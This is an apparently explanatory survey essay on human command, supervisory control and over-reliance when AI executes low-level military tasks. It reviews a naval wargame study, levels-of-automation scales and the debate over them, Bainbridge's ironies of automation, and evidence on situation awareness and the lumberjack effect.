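# Human control and over-reliance when AI carries out low-level tasks under a human commander

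## What does it mean to command while AI carries out the details?

Armed forces and the researchers who work with them are building systems in which a human commander sets goals and allocates forces while software does the detailed work of steering, aiming, scheduling or searching. The commander may lose control over what happens, and may also rely on the software when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. Both problems are older than modern AI. Engineers and psychologists encountered them with autopilots and in paper mills, and armies have argued since the nineteenth century about how much a commander should leave to subordinates.

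### A commander with five aircraft

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes a small experiment that illustrates most of the problem. Each player commanded an aircraft carrier and five aircraft against an enemy carrier with five of its own. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player typed into a chat box how many aircraft should defend the home carrier and how many should attack the enemy's. The player had 30 seconds to decide while the game kept running. Software flew the aircraft and picked their targets. Two AI advisers, DefenseAI and OffenseAI, each recommended a number of aircraft for its own region, which the player could accept or ignore.

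The game uses AI in two roles. Executing AI carries out a human's order and chooses the detailed actions itself, as the game's flying and aiming software does, though some of that software is fixed code. Advising AI, also called a decision-support system, recommends a decision that a human may accept or reject.

It is natural to sort the decisions into levels. The balance between attack and defence over the whole game is strategic, how many aircraft to launch this minute is tactical, and which way to turn and what to shoot at is low-level. (Soldiers reserve "strategic" for something grander than five aircraft. The words are relative to the contest at hand.)

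The level of a decision is a poor guide to how much it matters. In this game, the score depended most on when the defenders took off. Each aircraft stayed active for at most two minutes after launch, so a player who launched everything at the first sight of the enemy soon had nothing left. Players who launched defenders late and a few at a time scored higher, while the timing of the attack made less difference. If the designers had automated launch timing along with steering because it looks like a detail of execution, they would have given the software the decision that most affected the score.

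Targeting could matter in the same way. Even under a good allocation, an aircraft that chases the nearest enemy instead of the one closing on the carrier might lose the game. The experiment did not vary targeting, so it cannot settle this. Parakh and Feigh asked players whether they had felt the need to control targets and whether the lack of that control had affected their reliance on the AIs, but their analysis covers only the moves in the game, not these answers. The U.S. Marine Corps' doctrine manual *Command and Control* gives a general reason to expect such effects. It describes battle as a complex system, in which extremely small influences can have decisively large results.

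The division of work between human and machine also shifts as machines improve. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, saw this in "centaur" chess, where a human and a computer play as a team. At first the humans handled strategy and the computers handled tactics. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) reports that as the programs grew stronger, the humans moved towards "quality control", checking that the computer's moves still served their broader plan.

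Similarly, the U.S. Marine Corps manual assigns computers to guide missiles in flight, because nothing else is fast enough, and leaves devising tactics to skilled and experienced people. Later, in the AlphaDogfight trial, a competition sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, an AI flying a simulated F-16 beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) presented the result as an opportunity for pilots to keep the high-level strategy and offload the "tedious" tactical tasks. That suggestion needs some care after the naval game, since a tedious task may still decide the outcome.

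### Supervision, command and control

Engineers call the player's position supervisory control, in which a human sets goals for automated systems, monitors them and intervenes when needed. Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, gave a strict definition in 1992: the human programs a computer intermittently and receives information from it continually, while the computer itself continuously senses and corrects. Some machines under this kind of control keep going until the human sees a reason to step in. Others carry out one instruction, report and wait for the next. In both cases the machine makes the fast corrections locally, so a slow radio link does less harm than it would to a pilot with a joystick. The slow link only limits how often the human can assign tasks and check on them.

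Military publications define "control" in different ways. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) treats "command and control" as one thing, the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over assigned forces. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from US Army researchers, separates the two. Command is the authoritative act of making decisions and ordering action, and control is the work of monitoring and influencing that action through direction, feedback and communication. In the U.S. Marine Corps manual, control is the feedback itself, the flow of information about effects that lets the commander adjust the next order. A commander who issues orders and hears nothing back therefore has command without control, however obedient the force is. This matters for AI because software can follow orders very closely and still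 leave the commander without feedback.

The same manual calls it a delusion to think that a commander can control a war with any precision. It contrasts the chess player, whose pieces go where he puts them, with a basketball team, whose members cooperate willingly. Part of its argument is that people try to survive, make mistakes and would not act like robots even if their officers wanted them to. That part is weaker when AI carries out the orders. The rest still holds, because the enemy and the weather are as hard to control as before, and software that chooses its own detailed actions adds some surprises.

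A popular view is that machines should handle control while humans keep command. In the U.S. Army War College podcast *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026), two faculty members who draw on repeated wargames argue that AI may help with the science of control but cannot take over the art of command. They fear that machines will rush people into decisions that are "tactically efficient yet strategically disastrous". Their argument rests on experience rather than measurement. A reply posted under the episode, apparently by someone at the college, is in slight tension with it. The reply describes an academic exercise in which a team of AI agents planned in parallel with a human team and produced broadly similar output.

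### Commander's intent

Armies already leave details to others through commander's intent, a statement of purpose and limits that lets subordinates choose how to act. McDowell and colleagues trace it to Helmuth von Moltke and other Prussian reformers, whose armies had outgrown their means of communication. In the U.S. Army version, the commander states the operation's purpose, the conditions that should hold at the end, and perhaps a few key tasks. The statement should be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The doctrine's model is Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up Johnston's army and get as far as he could into the enemy's country, but left him "free to execute it" in his own way.

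An executing AI resembles the recipient of such a letter in that it gets a goal and resources and works out the rest. But Grant also asked for Sherman's plan of operations, and Sherman's reply six days later showed that he understood the point of the campaign. Army doctrine calls for commanders to explain their intent in person where possible, so that subordinates can clear up specific points at once, whereas the aircraft in the naval game received only a number.

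Human subordinates also have a duty to depart from orders that no longer fit. Doctrine calls this disciplined initiative, and the U.S. Army requires it when an order no longer applies or a threat or opportunity appears. In the fictional battle that opens the U.S. Marine Corps manual, a lieutenant ordered to seize a hill after a five-minute bombardment radios back that the hill is deserted and her platoon can walk up. An aiming program sends no such message unless a designer provided for it. A trained system may keep acting and appear confident in a situation unlike its training, a danger that Parakh and Feigh raise about their own kind of AI.

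Under army doctrine, subordinates answer to the commander for how they use delegated authority, while the commander remains solely responsible for what they do with it. When software replaces the subordinate, the commander is still responsible, but there is no subordinate to answer for how the authority was used.

The comparison is still useful, and future systems may fit it better. McDowell and colleagues envision software that takes objectives, corrections and prohibitions in ordinary language and asks for help when it needs it. They also warn that many slow military habits, such as repeating an order in several forms or restating a concept in one's own words, exist to build understanding and trust, and that projects to introduce new technology often aim to replace them.

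### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about autonomous weapons use a coarser vocabulary, which Bonnie Docherty set out in a Human Rights Watch report of 2012. With a human in the loop, the weapon acts only when a human starts the action. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself and a human may abort. With the human out of the loop, no human action is involved. (The "out-of-the-loop problem" in psychology is something else, a supervisor's loss of awareness and skill.)

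The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" are less informative than they look. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a study that compares expert humans with language models in a wargame, includes two settings for automated defences. In the first, the AI chooses the targets and the defences fire automatically, so a human is on the loop only if someone has the time and means to stop a shot. The second setting, "AI decides target/human decides firing", puts a human in the loop, but only to approve or refuse targets the AI has chosen.

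The labels are more useful when applied to one function at a time. The player of the naval game is in the loop for allocation but out of it for targeting, so a single label for the whole system would be misleading. Numerical scales of automation grade human involvement in finer steps.

### Why the evidence is mostly about advice

If the human does nothing, an AI that executes tasks goes ahead, while an AI's advice normally has no effect. A tired or distracted commander may therefore miss the benefit of an advising AI, but may fail to prevent the errors of an executing one. So we can't use the rate at which people accept bad advice to infer how often they would let a bad action run.

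Most studies of over-reliance nevertheless test AI that gives advice. Parakh and Feigh survey earlier research on bias in work with AI and find mainly studies of single decisions or a single AI agent. Their examples come from intensive care, web search and kitchens, where people judge whether footage complies with the rules. They do not count how many studies used AI that carries out tasks and how many used AI that advises, but in these examples the AI provides information to a human who makes the decision.

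The reason is probably convenience. Advice comes in discrete pieces, so an experimenter can plant a wrong recommendation, record whether the participant accepted it and compare the choice with a known answer. Reliance on an executing AI consists largely of not intervening, which leaves little to record, and the experimenter has to work out what would have happened if the participant had intervened. Parakh and Feigh ran into this problem even with an AI that only gave advice, because participants made a sequence of decisions. Once a player departed from the recommended moves, the game entered a different state and the AI produced different suggestions, so players no longer faced the same test.

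The two jobs can also overlap. The planning software that McDowell and colleagues imagine is an adviser that proposes courses of action and leaves the final choice to a human. But each proposal would contain far more detail than today's plans, so a commander who picks one of three would accept many low-level choices that no human has looked at separately.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

People often say that commanders "trust" an AI when they mean that commanders use it. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review whose terms the field still uses, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the AI or following its advice. Trust encourages reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it because there is no time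 to switch it on, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

Whether a given act of reliance was a good idea depends on whether the AI was right.

| | Human follows the AI or lets it run | Human overrides or ignores the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

Lee and See mention real cases of both errors. Pilots trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the mills' potential gains.

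Calibration means a match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable the system is. Lee and See apply the same idea to trust and the system's capabilities. Matching the overall rates is not enough, because the commander also needs some way to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose an adviser is right in 80 cases out of 100, and that overriding it when it is wrong always gives the right decision. A commander who follows every recommendation gets 80 cases right and over-relies in 20. A commander who follows 80 per cent of recommendations at random has matched reliance to reliability exactly, but can expect to get only 68 cases right, by following 64 correct recommendations and overriding 4 wrong ones. The other 32 cases split evenly between over-reliance and under-reliance.

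In the field, and even in a game, it may be unclear which row of the table applies. DefenseAI tended to launch defenders immediately and in a batch, but launching them late and gradually scored better, so a player who copied its timing was over-relying on it. That judgment depends on the strategy that did best among the games people played, and Parakh and Feigh say they have no proof it was optimal.

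### Authority, causal control and the feeling of control

"In control" has at least three meanings, and people arguing about AI and command switch between them. Formal authority is the right to give an order and to countermand it. A commander has actual causal control if their choices, given what they know and have time to do, affect what happens. The feeling of control, which psychologists call the sense of agency, is the experience of being the one who causes an action and its effects.

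The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had full authority over its course but did not control where it went. Lee and See recount that the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew presumably felt in control the whole time, because they would probably have intervened if they had thought the ship was off course.

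The crew kept causal control in a weak sense, since a change of heading would have corrected the ship's course. But nothing prompted them to make that change, and for 24 hours their authority made no difference to where the ship went. A designer can provide this weak form of control by installing an override button. People who demand "meaningful human control" over weapons want more than that, including enough knowledge to see when the button needs pressing.

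## How are degrees of automation defined and measured?

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to rank ways of dividing work between humans and machines by level of automation, which is how much of a given function the machine performs and how much say the human keeps over it. For example, a commander whose approval an AI needs can stop it by doing nothing, but one who can only override it has to notice its mistake in time.

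### Ten levels for a single decision

The best-known scale comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people could control submersible vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Nobody could yet build a robot that did such work alone. As Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) recount in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Sheridan and Verplank offered levels as a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without needing all of it. Their table filled three pages. Later authors usually cite a condensed version, which amounts to this:

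| Level | What the machine does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Find the options, choose and act |
| 2 | Lists every option | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose and act |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accept or reject it, and act |
| 5 | Recommends one and carries it out on approval | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Chooses and acts after a short wait | Veto before the time runs out |
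| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Read the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it "decides" to | Read whatever arrives |
| 10 | Chooses and acts, ignoring the human | Nothing |

Engineers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. In both, the machine selects an action and the human can prevent it, so they differ little until the human is too busy to check every proposal. Suppose a new proposal arrives every 20 seconds and a commander needs 30 seconds to check one. A third of the proposals will go unchecked. Under management by consent, these wait in a queue and some opportunities pass, whereas under management by exception they go ahead and the commander loses some control over what the machine does.

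An overloaded commander may also start approving everything to clear the queue. The system then behaves much like one that acts first and reports afterwards, although its designers would still rate it at level 5. The scale classifies what a design allows, and people can use the same design in different ways.

Levels 2 to 4 describe advising AI, since the human still has to act on the suggestion. The machine begins to act at level 5, but executing AI does not fit a single level. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step". Ordering four aircraft to attack is one such step, and the software that flies them then takes many more. In Parakh and Feigh's naval game, the player received a recommendation on how many aircraft to send, which is level 4, but could not choose which way the aircraft turned, which is near the top of the scale.

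Someone assigns a level by studying the design and judging which description on the scale fits best, since no instrument measures it. The numbers rank the levels but don't show how far apart they are. The step from 4 to 5 gives the machine the power to act, while the step from 8 to 9 changes only who decides when it reports.

### Rating four functions separately

Sheridan later helped to revise the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function gets its own rating from low to high. The four functions follow a simple model of how people process information, from sensing to acting. The aim was to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how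 far.

Take a commander who has six semi-autonomous drones and is looking for a missile launcher hidden in a valley. (The example is invented.)

| Function | How the work divides | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Drones aim their own cameras; the commander can redirect them | High |
| Analysing information | Software marks possible launchers; the commander judges which are real | Medium |
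| Choosing an action | Software offers three ways to assign the drones; the commander picks one or devises another | Low |
| Carrying it out | Drones fly their routes and avoid obstacles by themselves | High |

Now the designers raise only the third rating. The software picks an assignment itself and starts it after 20 seconds unless the commander objects. The cameras, the markings on the map and the flying don't change, and the commander still has the authority to stop any plan.

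Most seriously, the commander no longer sees the alternatives. Perhaps one plan searched the whole valley slowly, while another sent every drone to the likeliest hiding place and left the road unwatched. To choose between them, the commander had to decide how much risk to accept that the launcher would escape by road. The software now makes that trade-off using the weights its designers gave it, and shows the commander a single plan with a countdown.

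The commander also had to study the map to choose. Under the new arrangement, the drones keep working even if nobody studies it, so the commander may not know enough to veto sensibly. The design has removed one reason to look at the map, but it would take experiments to find out whether people actually stop looking.

The designers could give the commander more control by displaying the rejected plans or by allowing two minutes instead of 20 seconds. With either change, the rating for choosing an action would stay at level 6, and a single overall grade for the system, such as "fairly high", could also stay the same.

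### Who writes the list of options

Mica Endsley and David Kaber proposed another scheme in 1999, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. It also has ten levels and four functions, but divides the work differently. Its monitoring function covers roughly what the 2000 model splits into acquiring and analysing information. It splits choosing an action into two functions, generating options and selecting one. The last function in both schemes is carrying out the action. Each of Endsley and Kaber's levels fixes whether the human, the computer or both perform each function, whereas the 2000 model lets a designer set the level of automation for each function separately.

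In one package, "blended decision making", the computer selects an option and carries it out if the human consents. In another, "supervisory control", the computer generates options, selects one and acts, while the human monitors and steps in if necessary. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the term. An earlier scheme by Endsley and Esin Kiris had similar steps, which MITRE's *Lessons Lost* reproduces under the names "consensual AI" and "monitored AI".

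The most useful distinction for a commander is between generating options and selecting one. In Endsley and Kaber's "decision support", the human selects from the computer's options or adds others. In their "rigid system", the human still selects but cannot add options. The drone commander would move from decision support to a rigid system if the designers removed the ability to devise a fourth plan. The commander would still make every choice, but only among the plans the software presented.

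Johnson and colleagues criticize the 1978 scale for ranking listing options below selecting one. If the machine filters the list and the human has no other way to learn what is possible, the machine may hold more power when it lists options than when it selects one. The distinction between generating and selecting options also matters for performance, since Endsley and Kaber's participants did worse when they generated options jointly with the computer than when either did so alone.

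### Calling plays and shifting the division of work

All these schemes encourage designers to divide the work in advance. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed in 2007 that the human should instead divide it when delegating, as a team captain calls a play. The human and the software share a playbook of named plays. Each play has a goal and a set of subtasks, some of which the software can perform in more than one way. The human calls a play and adds as many or as few limits as the situation requires, such as which vehicles to use, where they may not go and when they must finish. The software then works out the details within those limits.

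The drone commander could call "search the valley" and add that two drones must stay over the road and none may cross the river. The first limit gives the commander back the trade-off that was lost when the software began to choose assignments, without requiring a decision every 20 seconds. A hurried commander could call the play with no limits, while one who distrusted the software could specify nearly every route, so the level of automation would vary from one order to the next.

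This comes closer to commander's intent than a number of aircraft alone. But the purpose must already be in the playbook, and the limits protect only against dangers the commander foresaw.

Research on robot swarms has run into the first of these restrictions. Nguyen, Hussein and colleagues (2023), in *Swarm Metaverse for Multi-Level Autonomy Using Digital Twins*, review a method called behaviour selection, in which an operator switches a swarm between programmed behaviours. Novices can learn it easily, but someone has to program every behaviour beforehand, the swarm adapts poorly when conditions change, and success depends on the operator understanding what the swarm is doing and timing each switch well. Another method lets the operator adjust the numerical settings behind a behaviour. This is more flexible but hard to use, because the settings affect the swarm as a whole only indirectly.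 A limit such as "do not cross the river" is probably easier to get right, since the commander can state it in terms of the outcome.

In adaptive automation, the division of work changes during the task, and the system may start the change. For example, it might take over navigation when the operator seems overloaded and hand it back later. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea's history, along with efforts to classify the operator's state, which such a system would need to do to take over at the right time. Some researchers call automation "adaptive" only when the machine starts the change, and "adaptable" when the human does, as with plays.

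Command also includes deciding when the level of automation changes. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* compares a computer that suggests a change with one that mandates it. A suggestion leaves authority with the human but gives them another decision to make, possibly at the busiest moment. A mandate removes that decision, along with the human's say over who does what. The study's hypothesis was that mandates would suit analysis and decision making, while simpler functions would go better under partial human control. People who want to preserve human command usually ask for roughly the reverse.

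*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which a pilot flies a Rafale fighter against ground targets, refuels in the air and avoids missiles and forbidden airspace. An AI can recommend that it take over the flying, or take over automatically when predefined criteria are met. In a preliminary study, average scores were highest with recommended takeovers, but the paper reports only averages and omits the number of participants. The study also did not include automatic takeover, which would test human control most severely.

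The same paper shows how loosely people apply these labels. Its introduction defines "manual" as the mode in which the human keeps full control and makes all decisions. In the pilot study, however, "manual" means that the human may switch on an autopilot, and a separate "reference" condition has no assistance. "Manual" flying in this study may well differ from "manual" flying in another experiment.

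Many studies have been cited in support of adjustable autonomy, but the quality of this evidence is uncertain. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experiments and other empirical studies of people working with AI. They concluded that such teams work best when, among other things, users can adjust autonomy and delegation across the phases of a task. They did not grade the quality of the studies because the studies differed too much for a common standard.

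### Are levels any use?

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy. The task force had reviewed many of the studies the department had funded and found them not particularly helpful to designers. The studies focused on the computer when they should have examined how the computer and its supervisor work together. They also implied that a vehicle operates at one level for an entire mission, although a system can be at several levels at once.

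Rating the four functions separately answers only part of this complaint. The division of work between human and machine may also change between take-off and attack, and a section leader and a mission commander delegate different things to the same drones.

Johnson and colleagues give an example of joint work that the levels leave out. In the detailed description of level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The human must therefore be watching and able to stop the machine, yet the table of functions doesn't include "stop". They propose that designers list what the human and the machine need from each other. To approve an action well, a human needs the reasons for it and some indication of the machine's confidence, while the machine needs the human's preferences and limits. Two systems at level 5 could differ completely on all of these.

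The other main objection is that levels predict behaviour poorly. Kaber, who helped create the 1999 taxonomy, raised it himself in a 2018 paper. He noted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, and he argued that descriptions nobody can connect to actual performance have little value for design. He did not want to discard levels, however. In his 2019 slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, he called for descriptive accounts of how people respond to each level, from which researchers could build more detailed frameworks.

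Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning think that more detail will not help. Their reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, examines a 2014 meta-analysis that found regular effects of the degree of automation across 18 experiments. Only four of the 18 used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning list how well the ranking of automation levels matched the ranking of routine performance on the main task in those four and in their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators. The measure runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The four experiments gave −0.82, 0, 0 and 1, and their own gave 0.

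Levels of automation may still affect experts, since those figures come from only five experiments, and Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the ranking method, which they took from the meta-analysis. But a designer of a military system cannot reliably predict from this literature how trained officers will perform at level 6.

They also report that several airlines wrote policies around a simple hierarchy of levels and later dropped it, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. One workshop is weak evidence, but the airlines' experience is more telling because they had trained and flown with the definitions before dropping them.

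Kaber argued for keeping levels of automation because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to give designers. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts poorly is not handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to believe the model. They also reject the suggestion that the field is still young, since it is 65 years old.

Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the four-function model, defends it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). (His reply appeared online before the issue containing Kaber's paper was printed.) He argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Sheridan defends his levels more modestly. In his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he writes that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either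 automated or not, and that they never intended their levels as guidance for designers.

Sheridan's reply works for the 1978 scale but less well for the model he published with Parasuraman and Wickens, which they presented as a source of such guidance. The critics seem to be right about prediction, but the old scale is still useful for the narrower purpose of stating who may do what. A weapon with "human oversight" may wait for approval or may act unless someone vetoes it, and anyone given only that description would need to ask which.

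### Autonomy in more than one dimension

Many of the difficulties come from measuring different things on a single scale. Johnson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency (the ability to do a task without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A robot vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient because it can clean a room unaided, while the Mars rover had little self-directedness because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly. An AI that carries out tasks for a human commander would ideally have high self-sufficiency and low self-directedness, and no single number can express that combination. Even self-sufficiency alone depends on the task, since almost any machine is fully self-sufficient if the task is small enough.

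The Defense Science Board's task force suggested asking three questions about a design: which rank of user delegates each function, how the division of functions changes over the mission, and what the wider system gives up for each gain. For example, a system tuned for the expected situation may become brittle in an unexpected one. These questions don't produce a score for comparing two systems.

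A more recent scheme sorts decisions into six levels by how abstract they are. Jonas Lundberg and Björn Johansson published it in 2020 as part of a method for tracing where human and machine control meet and how control moves between them over time. From least to most abstract, the levels are physical action, adjustments, standard procedures, trade-offs between values, goals, and the framing of the situation, meaning what kind of situation it is and why it matters. Paul and colleagues use this scheme and recommend that AI handle physical action and standard procedures, humans and AI share adjustments, and humans handle trade-offs, goals and framing.

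Paul and colleagues place timing near the bottom, among the adjustments, where the human sets boundaries and approves the AI's changes, yet timing mattered most in the naval game. The drone commander's assignments also determine whether anybody is watching the road, even though they look like a scheduling procedure.

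## What happens to performance and awareness when low-level work is automated?

Automation usually improves results while it works, but it can leave the human less able to step in when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and cockpits. Researchers still cite it in debates about AI.

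### The work that remains

Bainbridge describes designers who consider human operators unreliable and try to remove them. These designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong.

Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may perform like a beginner again. Taking over is also difficult because the process is already going wrong by then and needs unusual actions.

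Knowledge fades as well, because people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator taking over in an emergency may have only seconds.

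Experiments on vigilance found that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

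A person can't check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer makes them faster and weighs more factors than the person can. A supervisor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, yet the plant may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. An automatic controller can also compensate for a developing fault, so that the readings look normal until the problem is out of control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

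She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in general problem-solving. Her final irony is that the most successful systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

Fading manual skill matters less for a commander who has never flown a drone and cannot take over the controls. But to allocate drones sensibly, the commander still needs to know things like how long a search takes or how drones behave in strong wind. Doing the low-level work is probably one of the main ways to learn this.

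### Out of the loop

When automation fails and human supervisors have to take over, they are slow or make mistakes. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) lists the usual explanations: vigilance declines, supervisors become complacent about a machine that rarely fails, and they lose situation awareness, the ability to perceive and understand what is happening and anticipate what comes next.

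A supervisor has to stay aware of the state of both the automation and the world it acts on. Slides by Mica Endsley, an engineer who helped define situation awareness, include a possible example, the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg. The crew may have wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. If so, the automation did exactly what the crew had told it to do, but the crew did not know what they had told it.

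Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the loss of awareness in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach decisions, and varied how much control the participants kept. When the expert system failed, the participants had to decide alone. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Participants who had kept an intermediate amount of control did better than those under full automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because people shifted from active to passive processing, since under automation they could look at information without having to use it.

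That experiment automated decisions about navigation more than their execution. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) is closer to the case of a commander whose AI carries out orders. While the automation worked, its 30 participants benefited most from having the computer implement the actions. When it failed, they recovered less well if they had been taken out of implementation. However, awareness was higher when the computer selected the options, so the two experiments disagree on whether handing over decisions reduces awareness.

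*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes a third experiment, in which pilots had to track, monitor and target at the same time. Only the targeting was automated. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also released it. The pilots tracked worst when they had to target by hand. But they responded faster to the monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, even though full automation left them with less to do. Keeping the decision to fire may have kept them more alert in general, but response times alone don't establish that.

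### Eighteen experiments and a control room

The 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it performed a function at a higher level or took over later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so they averaged scores, from −1 to 1, for how closely the ranking of systems by automation matched their ranking by outcome.

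| Outcome | Experiments | Average match with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance on the main task after automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

As automation increased, people tended to perform better in routine operation but worse when they had to do the job by hand again. Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Reported workload and awareness also tended to decrease as automation increased.

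The evidence for the benefit to routine performance is much stronger than the evidence for the drawbacks. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided tests, only the gain in routine performance would remain statistically significant in this table. Five experiments showed a loss of awareness, four showed no effect and two showed a gain. Some of the "awareness" data consisted of errors, such as following wrong advice, which people can make for reasons other than poor awareness.

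The meta-analysis is best known for its claim that the danger rises sharply when automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, more automation correlated with better routine performance (0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). Onnasch and colleagues explain this by the "generation effect", in which people remember things better when they produce them themselves, and a person who chooses each action has to keep thinking about the situation. They recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from failure is a serious concern.

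The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, who both co-wrote the meta-analysis, had worked on both of those experiments.

AI that only recommends an action is also on the dangerous side of the boundary, even though the human still decides, so the boundary doesn't separate advising AI from executing AI. A commander who allocates aircraft while software picks the aircraft's targets is on both sides at once, because the commander chooses actions at one level and the software chooses them at another. This doesn't establish whether choosing the allocation keeps the commander aware of how the targeting is going.

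Jamieson and Skraaning pose the sharpest challenge to the lumberjack effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested for it with expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, and did not find it. Their doubts about levels of automation grew out of years of simulator work, and their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list experiments going back to 1997.

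In their earlier reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning reported no effect on routine performance. They also found that as automation of the plant's procedures increased over four levels, the workload that licensed operators reported did not change, but awareness rose considerably. The meta-analysis predicts that awareness would fall. Operators may have understood the plant better because they no longer had to work through each procedure themselves, though this is only a guess.

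Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues answered in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that weaknesses in the simulation, measures and results limit what Jamieson and Skraaning could conclude. Their objection is reasonable because the figures in the reply to Kaber include none for performance after the automation broke down, where the main harm should appear. Failure to find a difference is also weak evidence that none exists, unless the experiment was large enough to detect one.

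Balfe's *Impact of Automation*, a study of railway signalling, also gives some support to the optimists. It reports that perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted phases, and that performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. But the disrupted phases involved a disrupted timetable rather than a failure of the automation, so the study didn't directly test the lumberjack effect either.

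The trade-off is fairly well supported for students doing simple tasks but unsettled for professionals doing complex ones. Soldiers with a new AI system and a few hours of training may resemble the students more than they resemble licensed reactor operators.

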